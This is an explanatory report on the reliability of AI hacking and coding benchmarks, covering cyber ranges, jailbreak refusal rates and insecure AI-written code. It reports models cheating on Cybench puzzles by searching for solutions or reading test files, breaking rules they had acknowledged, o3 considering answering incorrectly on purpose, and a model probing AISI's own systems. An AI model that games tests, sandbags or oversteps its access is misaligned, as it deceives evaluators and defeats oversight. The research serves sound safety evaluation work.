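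All but two of the sixteen papers tested the AI on single machines, and none included active defenders. Every paper reported how often the attack succeeded, but only six tracked progress through intermediate steps, and only half stated how long a run could last. Happe and Cito add that hacking puzzles emphasise skills such as analysing compiled programs and writing new exploits. Professional penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, more often look for misconfigured software and known flaws. A model could therefore be mediocre at puzzles and still good at ordinary break-ins, or the reverse. The sample is small, and later experiments have included networks and defenders.

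These complaints also apply to benchmarks outside hacking and safety. For *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues gathered about 110 benchmark critiques from 2014 to 2024 and sorted them into nine groups, ranging from poorly documented data to commercial pressure for high scores. They collected only papers that criticise benchmarks, so their review shows the variety of faults but does not measure how common they are.

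### Models that looked up the answers

To find out how a model earned its benchmark score, someone has to read the trace, the step-by-step record of what the model wrote and did during a run. A review of the benchmark's design can't show this. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues read the traces of 1,518 runs of Cybench puzzles.

The team, from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models from seven developers on 23 puzzles of medium difficulty. Each run lasted at most 30 minutes or 1,000 steps, and the models could search the web. This matters because players often publish their solutions once a competition is over. Each model attempted every puzzle once under each of three sets of instructions:

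- The baseline instructions included no rule about cheating.
- The standard instructions told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution online or looking for the flag in the test's own files.
- The severe instructions listed the forbidden actions in more detail, announced that the test was monitored, and warned that breaking a rule meant automatic failure.

Kouremetis and colleagues counted it as cheating if a model searched the web for a solution to the specific puzzle or looked for the answer in the test machine's files, but they allowed models to read about general hacking techniques. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each trace, then a simple program looked for suspicious patterns that Sonnet had missed. Sonnet reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any that remained. Sonnet was also one of the 22 models tested, and the team didn't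 separately measure its accuracy as a judge beforehand.

Under the baseline instructions, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, or 41.5 percent. Cheating occurred in 78 of those passes (37.1 percent), and without them the pass rate falls to 26.1 percent. Of the 22 models, 21 cheated at least once. The exception, DeepSeek-R1-0528, solved no puzzles in that condition. The standard instructions reduced the share of passes that involved cheating to 14.7 percent, and the severe ones reduced it to 5.9 percent. Under the severe instructions, eight models still had at least one cheated pass, and in seven cases a model mentioned the rule and then broke it.

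The table shows results for the models whose baseline scores were most inflated, according to Kouremetis and colleagues, and for two others that scored well. A clean pass is one with no sign of cheating.

| Model | Baseline passes (of 23) | Baseline clean passes | Clean passes, standard rule | Clean passes, severe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
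| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Average of all models | 41.5% | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Cheating probably inflated scores by less than Kouremetis and colleagues conclude. They put the inflation at up to five times because GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, only two of them cleanly. When the standard instructions forbade cheating, GPT-5.4 solved nine cleanly. The clean passes in the baseline understate what these models can do, because a model that looks up a solution might have been able to find one itself. The average clean rate under either rule suggests that the raw score of 41.5 percent was too high by about 5 to 7 percentage points, rather than 15.

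For some purposes the raw scores were a better guide than the corrected ones. Opus 4.8 had one of the highest raw baseline scores but a mediocre one once the cheated passes were removed, yet it solved 20 of 23 puzzles honestly under the standard rule. The four models with the most baseline passes also had the most clean passes under the severe rule, although GLM-5.1 tied with the fourth. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, so Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that gaps of up to four puzzles can be due to chance.

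"Cheating" is also a debatable word for the baseline, because the team gave the models a search tool and no rule against using it, and a real intruder would search the web too. But a company's unique network has no published solution, so a pass that depends on one doesn't show that the model could break into such a network.

### Why earlier audits found less cheating

Earlier audits of the same benchmark suggested that cheating was rare. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, late 2025) reported that models had solved tasks by cheating in 0.3 percent of the Cybench logs held by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI identified four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. A 2026 audit called Meerkat, described by Kouremetis and colleagues, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4 percent.

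Part of the gap is arithmetic. CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, including failures. On that basis, the Dreadnode baseline is 78 out of 506, or 15.4 percent, instead of 37.1 percent. That is still about fifty times CAISI's figure, and several differences between the studies probably contribute:

- CAISI searched old logs that it had collected for other purposes. Most came from models older or weaker than GPT-5, and Hamin and Edelman treat the resulting rates as lower bounds.
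- Dreadnode gave its models dedicated web-search tools, whereas CAISI's had to reach the internet through their coding tools.
- Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search for the puzzle's solution even if the model didn't find one, so some "cheated" passes may have been the model's own work. Meerkat counted only runs in which the shortcut produced the pass.
- The Dreadnode baseline had no rule against cheating. Under the severe rule, cheated passes were 5.9 percent of all passes, which is much closer to Meerkat's 3.4 percent.

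Kouremetis and colleagues varied only the instructions, so nobody knows how much each of the other factors matters. Their comparison still shows that a cheating rate depends on the test set-up as well as the model.

CAISI's highest rate, 4.8 percent, was on its internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks a model to exploit a specific known flaw in a server. Some models instead flooded the server with data until it stopped responding, and the automatic grader counted this as a pass. Those passes don't measure skill at exploiting the flaw. But a business whose website is down may not care how the attacker did it, so disqualifying those passes could remove evidence of a real danger.

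The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found rule-breaking in its own hacking tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model analysed tried to cheat in some runs. The sample was five models with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives attempted cheating rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 and 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI regards its results as lower bounds because the language model that searched the records may have missed some cases.

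More capable models didn't cheat more often, which AISI attributes to differences in how developers train them. Asking the models afterwards was an unreliable check, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. One model tried to get into AISI's test systems from an outside service during a task that a set-up error had made impossible.

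Frequent attempts to cheat don't necessarily inflate scores. AISI's staff review the records behind its published results by hand, and as far as they know, those results don't include any passes obtained by cheating. Careful checking can keep a hacking score usable, though AISI warns that it takes time and may work less well as models improve.

Checking test runs for cheating can also fail to produce a reliable result. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheated runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. According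 to R&D World, leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The difference between 11 and 270 hours could easily change whether a developer rules out a danger.

### Scores that are too low

Reading the records also shows that some models deserved a better score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026). In this benchmark, a model acts as an airline's customer service agent and a simulated customer asks for changes or refunds. The researchers looked for tasks that almost every model failed, especially those where better models did worse, and checked the suspicious ones by hand.

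Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In some, the official answer contradicted the airline's written policy, and in others the customer's instructions were ambiguous or the database contained errors. A model's score was the proportion of tasks it completed in all five attempts. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average score across 13 models rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. The average nearly doubled, which is about what one would expect if the faulty tasks had been almost impossible to pass.

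Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on the benchmark, but in the same records, simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy, for example by granting an improper refund. An airline choosing between the two by score would have missed this risk. The factor of four is imprecise because the comparison used only 13 tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues note that low scores can also result from missing tools, grading bugs and refusals that count as failures. Bean and colleagues praise a study by Phuong and colleagues in which repeated trials showed that models could do some tasks they usually failed. This matters when a test is used to rule out a dangerous capability, because an attacker may be able to try many times.

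### Contamination, saturation and evaluation awareness

Contamination means that a benchmark's tasks or answers were in a model's training data, or that the model could find them during the test. The looked-up solutions in the Dreadnode study are the second kind. Kouremetis and colleagues cite another case from 2026, in which the company Datacurve examined SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench. Datacurve found that Claude Opus models had used the project's stored history of changes, which contained the real fix, in 18 to 25 percent of their passes.

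Contamination in training is harder to detect, because when a model remembers an answer, the record of its run may look like a quick, honest solution. Testers can use unpublished tasks, or change names and passwords so that a memorised answer no longer works. Happe and Cito warn that choosing only flaws announced after a model's training ended isn't enough, because attackers sometimes discuss a flaw before it is officially announced.

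A benchmark is saturated when leading models score near the highest achievable score, which can be well below 100 percent. OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified to remove impossible tasks from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6 percent of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of these, or at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. A model that fixed every bug properly might therefore score no more than about 84 percent, so faulty tests at least partly explain the apparent slowdown.

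Public hacking benchmarks have saturated too. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his company's agents had surpassed every public one within four weeks. Slater has an interest in saying this because he sells AI-based security testing, but Anthropic had also called the Cybench benchmark saturated, reporting a pass rate near 100 percent in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Kouremetis and colleagues object that Anthropic doesn't mention any check for cheating in the card. In their own runs, Opus 4.6 solved 17 of 23 puzzles cleanly under the severe rule, with a single 30-minute attempt at each. More computing effort can raise scores, so the lower result doesn't prove that Anthropic's figure was inflated.

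Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a dangerous model look safe, because the model may hide an ability or behave better than it would in real use. Kirgis and colleagues quote a 2025 case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that high scores would lead to a penalty, so it should "intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly. These examples show that the problem is real but don't establish how common it is.

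In the Dreadnode results, models tried to cheat in 33.0 percent of runs under the baseline instructions and in 8.5 percent under severe instructions, which said that the test was monitored, listed the forbidden actions and threatened failure. The drop therefore can't be attributed to the mention of monitoring alone. A developer who measured cheating only under such a warning might underestimate how often a model would take shortcuts for an ordinary user.

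### What would remain after repairs

Most of these faults look repairable. Testers can cut off internet access, write new puzzles, correct the grading and read the records. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which tightening the test environment cut successful exploits of the scoring by 87.7 percent. They also cite evidence that applying a checklist for sound design to CVE-Bench reduced its overestimate of performance by 33 percent. Defenders of benchmarks can fairly say that a bad test shouldn't discredit testing in general.

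Kirgis and colleagues accept that a perfect benchmark wouldn't need log analysis, but doubt that anyone can build one. Designers can't foresee every shortcut, particularly on long tasks that give a model thousands of chances to find one. SWE-bench Verified, itself an attempt to repair SWE-bench, supports their view. Log analysis is also limited, because it often relies on language models to judge other language models. In one comparison cited by Kouremetis and colleagues, the best model correctly judged whether an agent's actions were risky about 74 percent of the time.

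Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict what a model will do elsewhere, so it matters whether the model's method would work outside the test. They are replying to another objection, that only success counts because a criminal won't follow the rules of a test. Knocking a server offline might work elsewhere, but reading an answer from a test machine's files wouldn't. A tester who wants to estimate danger therefore has to separate the shortcuts that depend on the test from those a criminal could use, instead of deleting them all.

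Some repairs make a test less realistic. Cutting off internet access stops a model from finding published solutions, but it also removes the manuals, software and discussions of known flaws that a real attacker would use. The model's score could then be too low.

Almost all of the hacking studies that Happe and Cito reviewed used a single machine as the target, with nobody defending it. Honest runs and correct grading would not change that. For example, the audit found no sign of cheating in any of the 20 puzzles that Opus 4.8 solved under the standard rule, so they are sound evidence that the model can solve such puzzles, but not that it could break into a defended network.

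## Hacking experiments, from single puzzles to defended networks

Researchers can find out how much a missing piece of context matters by adding it to the test and seeing how the score changes. In hacking tests, they have replaced textbook exercises with real code, single machines with small networks, and weak networks with one that security experts had tried to protect. Most of the evidence on networks comes from AISI. Nobody was defending the networks during its tests, so even the most realistic one doesn't fully reproduce a real break-in.

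### Textbook code and real code

The cleanest comparison comes from *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which had AI agents attack defences against adversarial examples, images altered to fool a computer. Each agent received a description of a defence and its code, and had to write a program that produces images that get past the defence.

Twenty-four of the defences were exercises from a Google self-study course, whose creators had rewritten published defences to be as simple as possible. Another 51 were real research code. To find these, the team searched more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them to 211 suitable ones with public code, and kept the minority whose code they could still get to run.

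An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the exercises but only 13 percent of the real defences. The agent that did best on the real defences broke 21 percent of them and 54 percent of the exercises. The first agent's exercise score was about 5.8 times its score on real defences, and the second agent's was 2.6 times, so dividing every exercise score by the same number would not correct for the difference. Anyone who chose between the two agents by exercise score would also have picked the one that was worse at breaking real defences.

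Both sets involve the same kind of attack, which makes the comparison unusually fair. A model might have remembered published attacks on some of the real defences, but success hardly rose even when the team gave a model the relevant attack paper. Still, the two sets contained different defences, so the exercises may have been easier for reasons other than their tidy code. Research code is also messier and worse documented than commercial software, but much shorter. Carlini and colleagues add that the web has thousands of tutorials on common kinds of break-in and far fewer on fooling image classifiers, so models might do better against ordinary targets.

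Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, but a similar gap has appeared in much stronger models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws that Anthropic also uses, and 39.0 percent on a newer version made up of flaws from the previous three months. Both versions use real flaws in real software, so tidy code can't explain this gap. GPT-6 Astra's training data may have included discussions of the older flaws, or the newer flaws may have been harder.

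The 39 percent is still much more worrying than the 75 percent on exercises in 2025, because an attacker who can exploit even one new browser flaw may be able to use it against many people.

### From one machine to a network

AISI began by adapting public hacking puzzles. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these were too simple for testing advanced systems and that the institute was moving to cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where an attacker must chain many steps to reach a goal.

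AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker succeeds by stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers group these steps into nine milestones to see how far an unsuccessful attempt got. Another range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and imitates an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a factory or power station. In both ranges the attacker starts with access to the network, no defender reacts, and there is no penalty for setting off an alert.

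*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on the two ranges. Each attempt had a fixed limit on tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8.

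The best single attempt by any model reached 22 of the 32 steps, but more than half of the work remained. An expert would need about six hours for those 22 steps and about 14 for the whole range. These estimates are rough, and AISI has since put the whole range at roughly 20 hours. On Cooling Tower, the newest models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps out of seven and never got past three.

In February 2026, according to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 could solve nearly every puzzle in Cybench, a standard set of hacking puzzles, but it still could not get through a small network that nobody was defending. A government that relied on the puzzles alone would have overestimated what the model could do to a company.

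That overestimate was out of date within about two months of the February results. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

### The effect of computing effort

How far a model gets also depends on how much its operator spends. In the seven-model study, performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget, which for a given model means roughly:

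**Steps completed ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)**

The constants a and b differ between models, and b is the number of steps that each tenfold increase in tokens adds. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. A 59 percent gain would take a model from 9.8 steps to 15.6, so b would be 5.8 and each doubling of the budget would add about 1.7 steps.

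By this formula, the next 5.8 steps would require a billion tokens, so returns diminish quickly. But the cost is small for a criminal. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and spending more takes no technical skill. The study found no sign of a plateau up to that budget. A tester who stops at 10 million tokens therefore can't rule out that someone with a hundred dollars would get much further with the same model.

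The software around a model can matter as much as the budget. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and that only Claude Mythos finished. Adding an inexpensive harness, which is software that runs a model and connects it to its tools, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. The first ranking had partly measured how well each model coped without that harness, which an attacker would have no reason to leave out.

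### Single skills and whole attacks

AISI still uses self-contained tasks alongside the ranges. Each task tests one skill at one of four levels of difficulty, the highest of which typically requires ten or more years' experience in cybersecurity. The same models attempt both kinds of test, so the results show whether performance on single skills predicts performance on whole attacks.

dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports scores on the expert tasks from spring 2026. The range results in the table come from two later AISI publications, the comparison of open-weight models and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are ones that anybody can download and run.

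| Model | Single tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% of expert tasks | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% of expert tasks | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts (newer version) |
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Mythos Preview on expert tasks and well behind it on the network. The network result could be due to chance. If the two models were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as wide as six completions to three would occur more than a third of the time. The comparison is also less reliable because the Mythos scores come from different versions of the model. AISI received a newer version after its first tests, and that version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10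 attempts. Both versions had the same name, so an outsider would have had trouble noticing the change.

Scores on the single tasks did separate the two models that could carry out a whole attack from the two that hadn't, though they didn't reliably rank the two that could. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved around 70 percent of the expert tasks, and both completed The Last Ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 solved about half, and neither completed it.

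The results for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, differ more clearly between single tasks and the network. On 70 single tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did relatively worse on the network than on single tasks.

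AISI treats the range comparison as the weaker evidence because it has many single tasks and only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The difference between the two measures still matters to defenders, who want to know how long they have before anyone can download a model as capable as today's best. The answer is four months by one measure and nearly seven by the other.

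Models that score similarly on single tasks may perform very differently on a network because small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. With no second tries, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 32-step attack about 3 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time completes it 52 percent of the time. On a set of puzzles, those two models would be only eight points apart, and a tester might call the difference minor. These numbers are only an illustration, but puzzle scores could in the same way make the earlier models look too dangerous and then make the jump to their successors look too small.

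### A trend that was too slow

AISI also uses its single tasks to track the pace of progress. Like METR, it calculates a model's time horizon, but at a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

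The February estimate had reasonable support. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's results for software tasks imply a similar figure of 4.2 months. AISI also warned that the curve described past results and was not a prediction. But people preparing for attacks need some expectation of what is coming, and both versions of the curve were too low.

Nobody can say by how much, because the suite has too few long tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest is estimated at 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare models over the years. Without it, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit and the simple software around the models both lower the scores, so the test understated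 what models could do even before they could solve its hardest tasks.

The human timings add some uncertainty in the other direction. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If the estimates for long tasks are too high, the models' time horizons will be too high as well.

### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the security design. The range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find in the earlier ranges, as a puzzle designer would, but it planted none in this one. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026),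 the purpose was to test whether a model could find and use its own route in a network whose designers had thought through likely attacks.

The models received a goal, administrative control of the research systems, and no further guidance. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
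|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A technical fault unrelated to the model cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The fastest successful run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, not an AI attacker's time with a human's.

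Besides applying known methods, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, according to AISI, which had not seen models do this in its ranges before. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had already raised its forecasts repeatedly that year.

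GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this one network. If the model's true success rate on it were below 78 percent, it would succeed in all twelve runs less than 5 percent of the time. The runs provide much less evidence about other networks, because they all had the same target. Brunswik criticized psychologists for sampling many people but only a few situations, and his criticism applies to cyber ranges as much as to puzzles.

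Scores on single challenges ranked GPT-6 Astra above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but gave little hint that Astra would solve Zero Energy every time and Sol never would. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports average success of 100 percent for Astra and 94 percent for Sol on single challenges in simulated network attacks. In finding and exploiting flaws, the figures were 100 and 85 percent. AISI says Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

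The result also supports OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical. AISI concluded that both Astra models had met one of OpenAI's conditions for that rating by devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a goal.

### What Zero Energy left out

The hardened network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team monitored or responded to alerts, so the test can't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do lasting damage in a real company. Irregular's evaluation gives some reason to doubt that a model could avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent on its evasion challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent, so the large improvement elsewhere hardly extended to evasion.

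Without defenders, the two Astra models have the same perfect score, but speed would also matter if someone were watching. If, for illustration, a security team had a 5 percent chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would go unnoticed 45 percent of the time, and one lasting 42.6 hours only 11 percent of the time.

AISI also unintentionally helped the models by misconfiguring the network, which gave them more access to internal systems at the start than planned. They had no passwords or accounts, but according to Thesis9, AISI thinks they effectively began like an intruder who already has a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it can break in. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

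Zero Energy differed from a typical company in several other ways. AISI had switched off one of Windows's built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that most organisations accumulate. Intruders often get in through old systems and careless users, so their absence may have made the attack harder. These differences may also explain why Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while AISI watched it take over a hardened network. The two organisations used different targets, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

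AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". A larger budget, better software or a human guide might improve the results. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

The tests also ran with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. By that measure, the public version of Astra, the stronger hacker, complied about a fifth as often as Sol. A criminal who can't get past the safeguards might therefore get more help from Sol, at least on tasks that both models can do, while one who can get past them has access to something close to what AISI tested.

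AISI's ranges measure ability, not propensity, because the institute instructs the models to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes the institute as saying that Mythos Preview was "explicitly directed" to attack in the earlier tests.

### The response of the National Cyber Security Centre

The NCSC published its own assessment on the same day. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh argues that progress in AI changes the calculation of risk for every organisation. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency warns against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially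 those that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic protections.

If a model can take over a network that experts tried to secure, it can probably take over many that nobody has looked after. This inference is better than the usual one from a puzzle to a company. The unintended foothold weakens it, because a real attacker would first have to get in. The NCSC adds that such attacks would probably be detectable, which only helps a company that has someone watching and ready to act.

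The NCSC's practical advice is mostly familiar. It wants organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, replace old ones that they can't update or monitor, and install security updates within hours instead of days. It also considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. That is reasonable given the results on AISI's ranges, where no model could complete even The Last Ones until April 2026.

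The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. KBY Technologies attributes this forecast to AISI's findings that such models trail the best closed ones by four to six months. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the forecast depends on a lag measured on easier tests holding on a much harder one. GLM-5.2 was further behind on a network than on single tasks, which suggests that open-weight models could take longer to catch up. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and its forecasts for the leading models had repeatedly been too cautious.

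## Coding experiments, from passing tests to safe working software

AI models both write and attack software, and a program that works can still contain a security hole. The usual coding tests don't check for these holes, so researchers have supplemented them with tests that attack the finished program or check whether the model damaged anything while writing it. In separate studies, researchers have asked the people who run software projects whether they would accept a model's code, and have timed programmers working with and without AI.

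### A calculator that passes its tests

Suppose a website needs a calculator, and its owner asks a model for a Python function that takes whatever sum a visitor types and returns the answer. The model writes two lines:

```
def calculate(text):
    return eval(text)
```

Python's `eval` runs a piece of text as code and returns the result. For the prepared test inputs "2 + 3", "(4 - 1) * 6" and "10 / 4", the function returns 5, 18 and 2.5. It passes every test, so an ordinary coding benchmark would count it as a complete success.

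But `eval` will run almost anything. A visitor who types `open("passwords.txt").read()` receives the contents of that file, if the server has one, and a slightly different line would delete it. A safer version would first reject any text containing anything other than numbers, brackets and arithmetic symbols. Both versions give the same answer to every ordinary sum, so a tester has to think of typing something else to reveal the difference. Even the safer version would accept `9**9**9**9`, a power so large that calculating it could tie up the server.

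### Scoring security separately

*BaxBench* (2025) tests how well models build the backends of 28 web applications, including a calculator. A backend is the part of an application that runs on the server. The model has to build each one in 14 different programming frameworks, making 392 tasks. BaxBench first tests whether the program works and then attacks it. In the published version of the paper, OpenAI's o1 wrote working code for 62 percent of the tasks, the highest share of any model tested. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

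The newest results are better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (October 2026) reported three runs of the 28 applications, using two Python frameworks. With no reminder about security, the AI produced 23 to 26 working programs per run, and 16 to 18 of them withstood every attack. The other 25 to 35 percent of the working programs were open to attack. Some of the improvement may be due to the choice of frameworks, since both are popular and the original study found that models did worse with less popular ones.

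In one of these runs, security advice written to match the attacks raised the number of secure programs from 17 to 23. The AI could often write the safe version when told which dangers to avoid, but an ordinary user wouldn't know which ones to mention.

BaxBench programs are written from scratch, whereas professional programmers mostly add to existing software. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this second kind of work with a benchmark called SusVibes. Vibe coding means describing a program in everyday language and accepting what the model writes with little checking. SusVibes has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects that average 236,000 lines of code.

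For each task, the team found a past change that had repaired a security hole. They went back to the version just before the repair, removed the whole faulty feature, and asked an AI agent to write it again. The request described what the feature should do but did not mention the specific risk, although the agent got a general reminder to consider security. The project's own tests checked whether the new feature worked, and the tests that came with the repair checked whether the old hole was back.

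Claude Sonnet 4, running in software called SWE-agent, produced working features most often, succeeding on 57.0 percent of the tasks. Only 11.8 percent of its solutions were both working and secure, so about four in five of its working features had a security flaw.

One of these was a password check for Django, a popular web framework. The secure version does extra work when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent left this out, so someone who timed the responses could work out which usernames exist. An ordinary test of the password check would be unlikely to detect a timing difference of a fraction of a second.

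Hints helped less in Zhao and colleagues' study than in the BaxBench rerun. When they told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, the share of its solutions that were secure rose from 11.8 to 15.1 percent, and the share that worked fell slightly, to 55.4 percent. When they had the agent work out the likely weaknesses itself, 14.5 percent of its solutions were secure and 50.0 percent worked. The two studies used different models and tasks, so it isn't clear why hints helped so much more in the BaxBench rerun.

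### Newer models on the SusVibes tasks

The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* lists 21 pairs of coding tool and model, tested up to the end of May 2026. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) adds results from September. Endor Labs benefits from bad news about security because it sells software meant to make AI-written code safer, but these are the most recent scores on the SusVibes tasks.

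| Coding tool and model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code with the hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 87% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
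| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |

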